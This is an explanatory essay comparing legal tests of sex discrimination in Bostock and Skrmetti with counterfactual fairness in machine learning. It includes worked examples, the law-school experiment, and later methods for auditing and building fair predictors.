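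They prove that three definitions of a fair classifier agree whenever no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones. The first requires the classifier to pass the flip test among possible people. The second requires every decision to have at least one explanation free of protected features, and the third requires all of its explanations to be free of them. Their examples show that the definitions can disagree when such links exist. Being a woman doesn't determine whether someone supports the Yankees, so an employer who fires female Yankees fans fails all three definitions. The problem arises with features such as orientation, whose definition involves sex.

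However, the explanation test does not settle *Bostock*, because the result depends on which features are recorded. If they are sex and the sex a person is attracted to, the only explanation for dismissing Bostock includes both, so the decision is unfair. If orientation is also recorded, "is gay" is a more general explanation than "is a man and attracted to men", because it also covers the lesbian employee. It therefore replaces that explanation, and the decision counts as fair unless orientation is itself protected. This is a more formal version of Alito's argument from the four employees.

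Cooper and Bousdira treat the choice of which features to protect as a separate question. If race is protected, they think it natural to also protect a feature such as "of the same race as X". In an example about adoption, they protect whether the two prospective parents are of the same race, because using that feature could discriminate against mixed-race couples. Anyone who likewise protected "of the same sex as the person they love" would find the dismissals unfair. But they do not think every feature linked to a protected one should be protected. For example, being on maternity leave requires having a job, but that is no reason to protect employment status.

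### Bisexual employees

Bisexual employees are a hard case for the Court's version of the test. Suppose an employer dismisses anyone who is bisexual. If a bisexual man's sex changes and the sexes he is attracted to stay the same, he becomes a bisexual woman, whom the employer would also dismiss. Holding his orientation constant instead gives the same result, so in this case his sex is not a but-for cause under either coding.

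Some employers noticed this soon after *Bostock*. The conservative legal group America First Legal filed an *Amended Complaint* (2021) in which plaintiffs including Bear Creek Bible Church in Texas asked for a declaration that an employer may refuse to hire bisexual people if it considers bisexuality equally unacceptable in men and women. They also asked the court to approve rules of conduct that would lead to the same result if the employee's sex were different. In October 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas granted part of their request. It held that the policies before it on sexual conduct, dress codes and restrooms did not violate Title VII, but it ruled for the defendants on policies concerning bisexual conduct. Other courts need not follow this decision, which came from a single trial court.

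The ruling on bisexual conduct is hard to derive from the simple but-for test, but other language in *Bostock* might support it. Gorsuch describes discrimination in two ways that usually coincide. In one, the employer would have chosen differently had the employee's sex been different (659–660). In the other, the employer fires a person for traits or actions that it would tolerate in someone of the other sex (658). Suppose an employer dismisses everyone who is attracted to their own sex, including a bisexual man. The second description fits because the employer objects to his attraction to men, which it tolerates in women. The first does not fit because, if he were a woman, the employer would have dismissed her for her attraction to women.

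The choice of comparator depends largely on what the employer was reacting to. If a manager fires a bisexual man after meeting his husband, the natural comparator is a woman with a husband. She would have kept her job, so the ordinary but-for test is easily met. The hardest case is an employer who accepts gay and straight employees and objects only to those attracted to both sexes. He objects to bisexual men and women alike, so neither of Gorsuch's descriptions fits. An employee might still argue that sex was a motivating factor, since that standard does not require a different outcome, but it would be hard to say what part the employee's own sex played in the employer's thinking.

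### Diagnosis in United States v. Skrmetti

Five years after *Bostock*, in *United States v. Skrmetti*, the Supreme Court of the United States (2025) had to choose a comparator again. A Tennessee law forbids doctors to give minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between one's sex and gender identity) and related diagnoses. It allows the same drugs for other conditions, such as a congenital defect or precocious (unusually early) puberty. The plaintiffs sued under the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution, not Title VII, but relied on *Bostock*'s reasoning. They argued that the law lets a minor whose biological sex is male take testosterone to live as a male, but not a minor whose biological sex is female (slip opinion, 19).

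The majority disagreed and upheld the law. It left open whether *Bostock*'s reasoning applies outside Title VII. Three justices rejected that idea outright, as SCOTUSblog noted. But the majority said the reasoning would not help the plaintiffs even if it did apply. It considered a transgender boy, whose biological sex is female, who wants testosterone for gender dysphoria. If his sex changed to male, the law would still not permit the drug, because he "would lack a qualifying diagnosis" (19). With a permitted diagnosis, he could have the drug whatever his sex. The majority therefore concluded that neither his sex nor his being transgender is a but-for cause of the denial.

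The majority describes a different example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent. A girl has facial hair that she feels is inconsistent with her sex, and the law lets a doctor prescribe drugs to suppress it. If she were a boy who wanted the same drugs for the same purpose, the law would forbid them. Sotomayor argued that if the diagnosis changes with the patient's sex, this only shows that both sex and diagnosis are causes. The majority replied that nothing determines what the new diagnosis would be. The girl's hirsutism, or male-pattern hair growth, might become gender dysphoria, for which the law forbids the drugs, or precocious puberty, for which it allows them. A gay man's orientation, by contrast, "automatically switches to straight" when his sex changes (20).

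That contrast depends on the coding from *Bostock* but does not justify it. Changing the man's sex automatically changes his orientation only if the sex he is attracted to stays the same. We could instead hold his orientation constant, in which case the sex he is attracted to would have to change. The majority has a clear rule that only what must change by definition may change along with sex, but someone has to decide what to hold constant before the rule can be applied.

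The plaintiffs and the majority also coded the facts differently. The plaintiffs recorded a minor's sex and the sex the minor wants to live as, a pair with the same structure as a person's sex and the sex that person is attracted to. The majority recorded the drug and the condition it treats, which together are what it means by a medical treatment (12). The testosterone example depends on this choice. The majority says a boy who wants testosterone needs a permitted diagnosis, but elsewhere it describes the law as allowing these drugs to minors of any sex "for other purposes" (13). The plaintiffs could reply that a boy who is not dysphoric has another purpose by definition.

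The majority addresses the danger of clever wording by discussing *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Court struck down a ban on interracial marriage. It writes that Virginia could not have saved its law by forbidding "any person" to marry someone of a different race, because the law would still have stopped Mildred Jeter, a Black woman, from marrying Richard Loving, a white man, while letting a white woman marry him (13). This comparison changes Jeter's race but not Loving's, just as Gorsuch keeps constant the sex that Bostock is attracted to.

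The best argument for treating *Skrmetti* differently is that a diagnosis gives doctors a reason to prescribe a drug, and the drug's risks and benefits may depend on the condition, so it is reasonable to compare patients who have the same illness. An interracial marriage gives a state no comparable reason to treat a couple differently. This is a serious argument, but it concerns which differences between people justify different treatment, and we can't decide that with a but-for test alone.

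### Whether there is a correct comparator

In *Bostock Was Bogus*, law professors Berman and Krishnamurthi (2021) criticize Gorsuch's comparator, although they think his result was probably right. They start from three facts about Bostock: he is a man, he is gay, and he is attracted to men. A woman can't be both gay and attracted to men, so Gorsuch had to change a second fact along with sex, despite claiming to change one thing at a time. Judge Diane Sykes had made the same point in a 2017 dissent in another court. Berman and Krishnamurthi accept that Gorsuch had to make some choice, but argue that he never justified his choice in a way that matched its importance.

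Berman and Krishnamurthi make the same criticism of survey evidence. Kevin Tobia and John Mikhail surveyed members of the public and concluded that ordinary people largely see sex as a but-for cause when an employer fires someone for their orientation. Berman and Krishnamurthi reply that the survey question held constant the sex the employee was attracted to. Respondents could work out what would happen to the comparator they were given, but nobody asked them whether it was the right one.

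They also argue that but-for causation is the wrong test of an employer's reasons. In their example, Libby stops at a Libertarian Party meeting on the way to dinner and arrives just after the restaurant has filled its last table. Had Libby not been a Libertarian, the restaurant would have had a table, but it did not turn Libby away because of Libby's politics. The example shows why the but-for test isn't sufficient on its own. It weakens *Bostock* less than it seems to, because Gorsuch also requires that the employer intentionally treat the person differently because of sex. The restaurant knew nothing about Libby's politics, so it could not have intentionally treated Libby differently because of them.

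The best reply to Berman and Krishnamurthi on the choice of comparator is that Gorsuch does give a reason for his choice, through the example of the mechanics and secretaries. A court that adopted the employers' method would have to approve that workplace too, or explain the difference. This reason relies on consistency with settled law, not on the logic of counterfactuals, so it does not show that the text alone leads to Gorsuch's answer. Berman and Krishnamurthi might be content with that, since they reject textualism, the theory that judges should decide what a statute requires from the meaning of its words, and think that American courts in fact draw on several kinds of consideration.

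Koppelman (2020), another law professor, defends the ruling more confidently in *Bostock, LGBT Discrimination, and the Subtractive Moves*. He has argued since the 1980s that discrimination against gay people is sex discrimination. By his definition, an employer discriminates on the basis of a trait if it treats someone worse depending on whether the trait is present. Suppose an employer that fires gay employees knows only that an employee is romantically involved with a woman. The employer must find out the employee's sex to decide whether the employee is gay, and it fires the employee only if she is a woman. Koppelman points out that under a Texas law against homosexual sex, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2003, prosecutors had to prove the defendant's sex.

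On this view, the employers' redescription just names the combination of two facts. Koppelman argues that we happen to have a common word for gay people and none for, say, people who suffer discrimination because of gender stereotypes, and that such accidents of language can't remove anyone from the statute's protection. He agrees that sex and sexual orientation are different concepts, but points out that "bird" and "ostrich" are different concepts too, even though every ostrich is a bird. He calls the opposing arguments "subtractive moves" because, in his view, they take gay people out of the statute by appealing to its cultural background rather than its text.

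Alito has two answers to arguments of this kind. The first is that many things are related to sex without being protected, such as a record of sexual harassment, which an employer may surely hold against an applicant (694). Koppelman's definition handles that example well, since an employer can tell that someone harassed a colleague without knowing the harasser's sex. Alito's second answer, that an employer might learn an applicant's orientation from a form and never learn the applicant's sex (690), is harder to rebut. Koppelman's employer starts with the sex of the employee's partner and needs the employee's own sex to work out the employee's orientation, while Alito's employer is told the orientation directly. Which case we treat as typical again depends on which facts we consider basic.

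The philosopher Robin Dembroff and the law professor and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann think this is a reason to distrust the test itself. In *Supreme Confusion about Causality at the Supreme Court* (2022), they argue that the but-for test has no definite answer in such cases until we have a theory of which treatment is wrongful. The table supports them, because "had he been a woman" fits two different people, and the verdict depends on which one we choose even though the facts about causes stay the same. If they are right, Gorsuch and Alito each used his own view of what sex discrimination is to pick a comparator, then presented that comparator as evidence for the view.

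The best reply is that the indeterminacy is limited. For most rules, such as the one about Yankees fans, every sensible way of recording the facts gives the same answer, so courts can use the but-for test without a theory of wrongful treatment. The answers conflict for traits that relate a person's sex to something else, such as the sex of a partner or the sort of work that people expect of each sex. Earlier decisions on interracial relationships and gender stereotypes already treat some of these traits as impermissible grounds for treating people differently. Those decisions favor Gorsuch's comparator, but a judge who relies on them is reasoning by analogy as well as by counterfactual.

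## Counterfactual fairness in machine learning

Gorsuch and Alito disagreed about which facts should stay the same if Gerald Bostock were a woman. Kusner and colleagues use a causal model to determine which facts to hold fixed. The comparator depends on the model's arrows, so two people who draw different arrows can still disagree about whether a prediction is fair.

### The definition

Let A be the protected attribute, X the other features on record and U the background variables. A predictor uses some of these to produce a prediction Ŷ, such as a score or a hiring decision. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute a and features x,

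P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute could take. The subscript A←a′ stands for an intervention that sets the attribute to a′. The left side is the probability that this person gets prediction y with their actual attribute, and the right side is the probability that the same person would get it with a different one. Kusner and colleagues explain that the test changes A while "holding things which are not causally dependent on A constant".

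In the formula, the vertical bar means "given". The X = x after it on both sides records what we know about the actual person, so that we can work out their U. It does not hold the person's features at x, so X may still change when A changes.

The condition applies to each individual. Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker condition, which requires only that an intervention on the attribute leave the average prediction unchanged. They rejected it because a system could meet it while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favor of the other half. Their definition also does not require accuracy, so an employer who rejects every applicant satisfies it.

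### Abduction, action and prediction

Suppose an employer uses a test that understates women's ability by 10 points:

X = U − 10 × Woman

Here X is the score and U is ability, which in this model does not depend on sex. A woman scores 70. Pearl's procedure for finding what she would have scored as a man has three steps:

1. Abduction: work out the background variables from the observed facts. Since 70 = U − 10, her ability is 80.
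2. Action: override whatever determined her sex and set Woman to 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream, using the ability from the abduction step. Her score is 80 − 0 = 80.

The rule "hire if X is at least 75" rejects her but would have hired her as a man, so it is not counterfactually fair. The rule "hire if U is at least 75" hires her either way, because her ability is 80 in both cases. Even under the rule that uses X, the many applicants whose ability is below 75 or at least 85 would get the same decision as a man or as a woman. That rule still fails because the definition requires the same decision for every applicant, and those with ability of at least 75 but below 85 would get different ones.

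The employer can't observe ability directly, so to apply the fair rule it has to add 10 points to each woman's score, which amounts to a cutoff of 65 for women and 75 for men. The rule satisfies counterfactual fairness only because it takes sex into account, and section 703(l) of Title VII bars employers from adjusting employment test results in this way.

Real scores also depend on luck. If luck adds or subtracts 5 points, a woman who scored 70 could have an ability of 75 or 85, and abduction gives a probability for each value.

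### Predicting from non-descendants

The simplest way to build a counterfactually fair predictor is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, called its non-descendants. For any given values of the background variables, changing the attribute leaves its non-descendants unchanged. A prediction computed only from them therefore stays the same, and so does its distribution.

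A predictor can also be fair without meeting this condition. The employer above computes ability as X + 10 × Woman, which uses both sex and a descendant of sex, but their effects cancel. The non-descendant rule requires only a correct causal graph, while exact cancellation also requires the correct equation.

If only a child's race is protected, the rule would let a lender use the mother's race to predict whether the child will repay a loan. The mother's race is a non-descendant because it affects the child's race and not the other way round. Kusner and colleagues reply that the fault would lie in the list of protected attributes, which should normally include the causes of any attribute already on it.

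### Three levels of assumption

How much information a fair predictor can use depends on how much its designer is willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded features that are not descendants of the protected attribute. The designer needs to know roughly which variables come before which, but no equations. The employer in the example could not use the test score at all, and in many real problems almost nothing is left.
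- At Level 2, the designer supposes that hidden variables, such as ability, influence the recorded features with some randomness. The predictor then uses whatever a person's features and protected attribute reveal about those hidden variables.
- At Level 3, the designer writes a complete equation for each feature, typically as a part that depends on the protected attribute plus an error term. The error term, which is whatever the attribute does not explain, becomes the input.

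Level 3 is easy to apply to the test scores. If women average 65 and men average 75, then a woman with 70 and a man with 80 are both 5 points above their group's average, and the predictor treats them alike. This works if the women and men who apply are equally able on average. If the test lowered women's scores by 10 points but the women were 4 points more able, the averages would differ by only 6 points, and the correction would fall 4 points short.

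The training procedure is the same at Levels 2 and 3. For each person in the training data, the algorithm draws several plausible values of the hidden variables. It then fits a model that predicts the outcome from those values and any recorded non-descendants. For a new person, it averages the model's predictions over plausible values of that person's hidden variables. The outcome in the training data may reflect discrimination, but the algorithm uses only the part of it that the fair inputs can predict.

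These models are most open to challenge in their hidden variables, because no experiment can fully confirm the equations. In a second study, Kusner and colleagues modeled 38,609 police stops of men in New York City in 2014. They assumed that race and a single hidden factor, which they labeled "criminality", determined whether officers frisked, searched or arrested someone, and that this factor was independent of race. They said that the model had no solid theoretical basis and served only as an illustration, but the calculations would have worked the same way if they had believed the model was sound.

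### The red car

Many organizations try to avoid discrimination by withholding the protected attribute from their software, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Kusner and colleagues use a car insurance example to show that this approach can create unfairness where there was none.

"Counterfactual Fairness" uses an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges careful members of that group.

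Some invented numbers make the mechanism visible. Half of all drivers are aggressive (U = 1) and half are calm (U = 0). Half belong to the group (A = 1) and half do not (A = 0), and the two traits are unrelated. X counts how many of a driver's last two cars were red, and Y counts accidents:

X = A + U

Y = 2 × U

An insurer that ignores race sees only X, the number of red cars a driver has had. Drivers with no red cars have no accidents, and drivers with two red cars have two accidents. Drivers with one red car are an even mix of calm group members, who have no accidents, and aggressive drivers outside the group, who have two, so they average one accident. The insurer's best prediction is therefore Ŷ = X. A calm member of the group has had one red car and pays for one predicted accident, but the same driver would have had no red cars and paid for no accidents if they were outside the group.

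If the insurer also uses race, it can fit Ŷ = 2X − 2A, which equals 2U. The calm driver now pays for no accidents, whatever their race. Kusner and colleagues prove that in any linear model with these arrows, a regression on car color alone is unfair, and adding race makes it fair.

Adding race to the inputs does not always make a predictor fair. Suppose segregated housing puts members of the group on more dangerous roads, which gives each of them one extra accident. Then Y = 2U + A, and a regression on X and A predicts Y exactly, so the insurer still charges people for their race. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about a university that predicts its graduates' success in a labor market that discriminates by gender. In both cases, a fair predictor would have to use only U.

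### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on the law-school survey that Alvarez and Ruggieri later reused, which covers 21,790 students at 163 American schools. The task was to predict a student's average first-year law school grade from race, sex, earlier college grades and entrance test score. They trained their models on 80 percent of the students and measured the errors on the other 20 percent. Because they believed that race and sex had biased all the grades and test scores, they could not use any of these variables at Level 1.

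In the Level 2 model, a hidden variable called knowledge, independent of race and sex, influences college grades, test scores and law-school grades. The Level 3 model uses race and sex to predict college grades and test scores, then keeps only the differences between the actual and predicted values. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical prediction error that gives large errors extra weight.

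| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, college grades, test score | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, test score | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | Parts of grades and test score that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were about 6 and 5 percent larger than the full model's. That increase is modest, but none of the models predicted grades very well, so there was little accuracy to lose.

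Kusner and colleagues checked fairness by assuming that their Level 2 model was true. They used it to simulate students with their actual race and sex and again with a different race or sex, then compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race clearly shifted the full model's predictions and had a smaller effect on the unaware model's. Each fair model is fair by construction if its own causal model is correct.

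Kusner and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had tested their method under conditions built to suit it. They answered that researchers usually evaluate causal methods this way, and that they wanted to see how the algorithm performs with limited data. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment as a test of an algorithm, but such an experiment can't show whether a real Black student would have received the same prediction had she been white. Even within the assumed model, the comparison is a weaker test than the definition requires, because predictions that rise for some students and fall for others can leave the overall distribution unchanged.

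### Losing less accuracy

Researchers have since worked out how much accuracy a predictor must lose to meet the criterion. In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) start with the most accurate predictor available, fair or not. They run it on the actual person and on the person's counterfactual, then average the two results, weighting each by the corresponding group's share of the population. Suppose the predictor rates an applicant's job performance at 60 as a woman and 80 as a man, and half of all applicants are women. The fair prediction is 70. It is fair because the person has the same two ratings, and therefore the same average, whichever sex they start from.

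Zhou and colleagues prove that no counterfactually fair predictor can be more accurate than this average. The proof assumes that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute and can be calculated exactly from a person's features and attribute. In the example, the fair prediction misses each of the two original ratings by 10, which adds 100 to the average squared error. The increase in error depends on how much the attribute affects the true outcome among people with the same background variables. In the original red-car example, the attribute has no such effect, so a predictor can be fair without losing accuracy.

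The method depends on accurate counterfactuals. If the estimated features of the counterfactual person are wrong by at most ε, and the prediction changes by at most L per unit of error, the remaining unfairness is at most L × ε. Small errors therefore cause little unfairness if L is not large.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (Rehill, 2023) improves the Level 3 correction by using flexible machine-learning models instead of simple regressions to remove the influence of protected attributes from both the features and the outcome. The method requires those attributes and the other features to contribute to the outcome separately. This would not hold if, for example, an extra year of experience raised men's pay more than women's.

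Some methods instead train a predictor with a penalty for differences between its predictions for a person and for their counterfactual. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) notes that with a large enough penalty, the predictor can give everyone the same score.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct a finished predictor without retraining it. The paper proves that, in its version of the Level 2 setting, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among people with equal hidden ability, which is stricter than demographic parity overall. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends counterfactual fairness to sequences of decisions, illustrates the difference with a university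 that could equalize admission rates for men and women by admitting only those women who had faced few barriers.

To make the correction, Generali Lince and colleagues rank each student against others of the same group and ability. They then find the prediction for a student of that rank and ability in each group and average these predictions across groups. On the law-school data, their error was 5.4 percent higher than an unrestricted model's, compared with 8.6 percent for the 2017 method based on estimated knowledge. About 1 percent of the original unfairness remained. When a neural network estimated the hidden ability instead, the error rose by only 0.2 percent, but 20 percent of the unfairness remained. Unfairness was measured in each case using that case's own estimate of ability, and Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist if the estimate is poor.

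### Learning with a partly known graph

All these methods need a causal model, or at least an estimate of the hidden variables. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to do without a complete graph. Data can often show that two variables are connected without showing which one affects the other, so a search algorithm typically finds a family of possible graphs. A feature may be a descendant of sex in all of these graphs, in some or in none. Using only the features in the last group guarantees counterfactual fairness, provided that the true graph belongs to the family.

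The difficulty is with features that are descendants of the protected attribute in only some of the possible graphs. Zuo and colleagues prove that no such features exist if nothing else in the graph affects the protected attribute. This assumption is plausible for sex, since a student's study habits, for example, do not affect it. Under this assumption, the designer can choose the fair features as well as someone who knew the whole graph.

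They tried this on records of 395 mathematics students. The algorithm found that sex affected study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends, which left the other features available to the fair model. That model's error was 3.51, against 3.49 for a model that used everything. Fairness increased error much more in simulated data with ten variables, where the average rose from 0.62 to 1.14. The method uses only Level 1, so it discards every descendant of the protected attribute entirely, and it assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones.

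*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) makes the search easier by grouping variables into clusters, such as all the results of a medical examination, and learning only how the clusters affect one another. But the method targets interventional fairness, which compares whole populations after an intervention, so it does not guarantee that each individual's prediction would stay the same.

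Other researchers use the family of graphs to audit existing systems. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that generates many plausible graphs and calculates how often decisions would switch under each. In one simulation, the researchers changed the protected attribute and counted how many unfavorable decisions became favorable. With no prior knowledge of the graph, an average of 21 percent switched, with a range of 0 to 60 percent across graphs. Once the researchers specified that the other features could not affect the attribute, the average rose to 58 percent, with a range of 50 to 67 percent. When they instead ruled out one arrow that did exist, the average fell to almost zero, and the audit indicated with high confidence that there was no discrimination.

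The same team audited three classifiers trained to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Although none of the classifiers used race, changing white defendants to Black in the causal models reversed 27 to 42 percent of the predictions that a defendant would not reoffend. The ranges around these figures were narrow, but this shows only that the causal graphs gave similar results. Graphs that share a false assumption can all give similar wrong results, as the simulation shows.

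*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also reports a range of values when the data do not determine a single one. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) deals with a different kind of uncertainty. It extends the criterion to systems that output a set of possible answers instead of one.

### Letting a trained model supply the causal knowledge

Some recent methods do not require the user to supply a causal graph. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models. Each model generated biased outcomes and the outcomes that would have occurred without the protected attribute's influence, and the network learned to predict the unbiased outcomes from the biased data. A user gives the network a real dataset and specifies which column is protected. The method still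 relies on causal assumptions, including that nothing else in the data affects the protected attribute. These assumptions are built into the choice of artificial models, where they are harder for a user to inspect than in a graph.

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) adjust the internal activity of a trained network. They give the network a person's record and a counterfactual version of it, measure how the internal activity differs, and shift that activity in the opposite direction when the network makes predictions. They tested the method with race as the protected attribute on the Broward County records and on a tool that estimates young children's risk of a urinary tract infection.

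They made the counterfactual records in two ways. The first changed only race, as in the attribute-flip test. In the second, a language model also changed any features it judged to be affected by race. They discarded 23 percent of the language model's records in one dataset and 32 percent in the other because those records conflicted with a causal graph estimated from the data.

Corrections based on the language model's records reduced the average difference between a person's prediction and their counterfactual's by 0.02 to 0.09 on a probability scale, and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Corrections based on flipped records usually reduced the difference more, but they lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 points and increased the difference in one of the four tests. Both versions mainly reduced the direct effect of race. The effect that passes through other features, which distinguishes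 counterfactual fairness from the attribute-flip test, stayed the same or grew slightly in several tests.

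## Where the two tests give opposite verdicts

An employer whose test understates women's ability by 10 points has two obvious rules to choose from, and each passes one test and fails the other. The score rule hires anyone who scores at least 75. The ability rule hires anyone whose ability is at least 75, which the employer calculates by adding 10 points to each woman's score. Consider a woman who scores 70 and so has an ability of 80:

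| Rule | Her actual result | Flip her sex, keep her score at 70 | Change her sex in the causal model, which raises her score to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rule | Rejected | Rejected | Hired |
| Ability rule | Hired | Rejected | Hired |

The attribute-flip test compares the first two results, and counterfactual fairness compares the first with the third. The score rule passes the flip test because it never uses sex, but it fails counterfactual fairness. The ability rule passes counterfactual fairness but fails the flip test, because she loses the extra 10 points when her record is changed to "man".

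The two rules differ only for women who score at least 65 but less than 75. The employer hires them under the ability rule but not under the score rule. Under the ability rule, though, men in that range have their own complaint, because the employer would have hired each of them if he had been a woman with the same score. Courts usually make this second kind of comparison. *Fair Enough?* (2023) quotes a standard formulation of the question in employment cases, which is what the employer would have done if the employee had been of another race or sex "and everything else had remained the same".

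*Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (2019) contrasts the two requirements in university admissions. It defines "equal opportunity" as the requirement that an applicant's chance of admission stay the same when sex changes but the test score does not. It notes that counterfactual fairness does not hold the score fixed.

### The same score or the same person

Kusner and colleagues knew that their criterion permits gaps between men and women with equal scores. In a supplement to their paper, they return to the equation X = A + U and consider a predictor Ŷ = λU, where λ is nonzero. Since U = X − A, the prediction equals λ(X − A). If one person's A changed, their X would change by the same amount, so U and the prediction would stay the same. But two people with the same X and different A get different predictions, which makes A look like a cause of the prediction.

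An auditor who tabulated the ability rule's decisions by score would therefore correctly find that women who score 70 get the job and men who score 70 do not. But the auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that the rule fails counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues add that such gaps can also appear when the data do not determine U exactly, because the best estimate of U still depends on A.

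The two tests also differ in when the change of sex takes place. Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, distinguishes two questions: whether a company would have hired a woman had she been born male, and whether it would have hired her had it perceived her as a man. Maria, the applicant who lost two years of work to childcare, would have nine years of experience under the first question but still only seven under the second. Xiang considers the second much easier to answer, because only the company's perception changes. The first also includes society's effects on her career before she applied.

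### Rules that pass both tests

A rule passes both tests if it uses neither sex nor any variable that sex affects, directly or indirectly. Such a rule is always counterfactually fair, and flipping sex in the input can't change the decision because the rule doesn't use it. For example, if sex has no effect on who holds a forklift license, an employer who hires everyone with a license passes both tests.

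No sensible rule based on the biased score can do this. To pass the flip test, a rule must treat men and women with the same score alike. To pass counterfactual fairness, it must treat a woman's score like a man's score 10 points higher. Together these requirements force it to treat scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 alike, so a rule that never prefers a lower score to a higher one has to hire everybody or nobody. (A rule that hired everyone whose score ended in 7 would pass both, since neither test asks whether a rule makes sense.)

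The employer could instead replace the biased test with a work trial that measures ability accurately for both sexes, and hire everyone who reaches 75. It would hire the same people as under the ability rule, but it would also pass the flip test, because it would no longer need to know anyone's sex to work out their ability. As with the two codings of a policy against gay employees, the result of the flip test depends on what the employer records as well as on whom it hires. A better test may also help a worker who brings a disparate impact claim, because she can cite it as an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

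### One arrow on the facts of Bostock

When we apply counterfactual fairness to an employer who dismisses gay staff, the verdict can depend on a single arrow. Suppose again that he records each employee's sex and the sex the employee is attracted to, and dismisses anyone for whom the two match. In the simplest causal graph, neither fact affects the other:

Sex → Dismissal ← Sex attracted to

If Gerald Bostock's sex is changed in this model, he is still attracted to men. He becomes a straight woman and keeps his job, so the policy is not counterfactually fair. Gorsuch made the same comparison.

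Now add an arrow from sex to the sex that a person is attracted to. Let a background variable, orientation, determine whether that is the person's own sex or the other one:

Orientation → Sex attracted to ← Sex

Sex → Dismissal ← Sex attracted to

Orientation is not a descendant of sex, so it stays the same when sex changes, which means the sex that Bostock is attracted to changes too. He becomes a woman attracted to women, and the employer also fires her. No employee's outcome changes, so the policy is counterfactually fair. The employers proposed this comparison, and Alito defended it.

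Causal modeling turns the dispute over comparators into a question about what affects attraction. This might seem to be progress, since there is evidence on that question. In a workforce of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with 40 gay employees of each sex, 40 men and 960 women are attracted to men. If sex had no effect on attraction, and nothing else affected both, those two numbers should be about equal. The difference therefore counts heavily against the first graph.

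But that does not make the second model right, because an arrow shows only that sex affects attraction in some people. At least two accounts fit the records. In each, think of 1,000 people and ask whom they would be attracted to as a man and as a woman:

- In one account, 960 would be attracted to the other sex whichever sex they were, and 40 to their own sex.
- In the other, 920 would be attracted to the other sex whichever sex they were, 40 would be attracted to men either way, and 40 to women either way.

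Under both accounts, 40 in 1,000 men and 960 in 1,000 women are attracted to men. Under the first account, all 80 gay employees would still have been gay had they been of the other sex, so the policy is counterfactually fair. Under the second, all 80 would have been straight and kept their jobs. Even an experiment that assigned sex at random could not distinguish the accounts, because it would measure only these two rates. Kusner and colleagues accept this limit, describing structural equations as "in general unfalsifiable" even with experimental data on every variable.

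Gorsuch compared Bostock with a hypothetical woman attracted to men, not with the person Bostock would have been if he had been born female, so the Court did not have to choose between these accounts. A researcher who adopted the second graph could therefore certify the policy as counterfactually fair, even though the Court held it unlawful.

One can also describe the disagreement without an arrow between sex and attraction. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) examines which features are constitutive of a social category, meaning that they are part of belonging to it rather than effects of belonging to it. On this account, anyone who changes a person's orientation along with their sex must treat orientation as part of being a man or a woman socially. The paper applies the idea to a comparison like the one in *Bostock*, but not to the majority's exact reasoning, because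 the Court assumed that sex was purely biological.

### Two comparators on real data

Alvarez and Ruggieri call a comparator who matches the complainant in everything except the protected attribute *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal"). They call one adjusted for that attribute's effects *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes made"). In their example, a university denies tenure to Clara, a mother with 12 publications, and to Mike, who also has 12, but grants it to Vincent, who has 18. Mike is Clara's *ceteris paribus* comparator. Vincent is her *mutatis mutandis* comparator if motherhood reduced her publication count by six. Alvarez and Ruggieri do not claim that either man is the correct choice in general.

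An older method called situation testing uses the first kind of comparator. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, adapted it to use the second. Their procedure for a woman who complains about a bank loan has four steps:

1. Use a causal model to estimate the record she would have had as a man.
2. Find a chosen number of women whose records are closest to her actual record.
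3. Find the same number of men whose records are closest to her estimated record as a man.
4. Compare the rejection rates of the two groups.

Situation testing differs only in the third step, where it looks for men whose records are close to her actual record. The groups matter because courts may want evidence of a pattern, and a single comparison could reflect chance. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), a later version, extends the method from one protected attribute to several.

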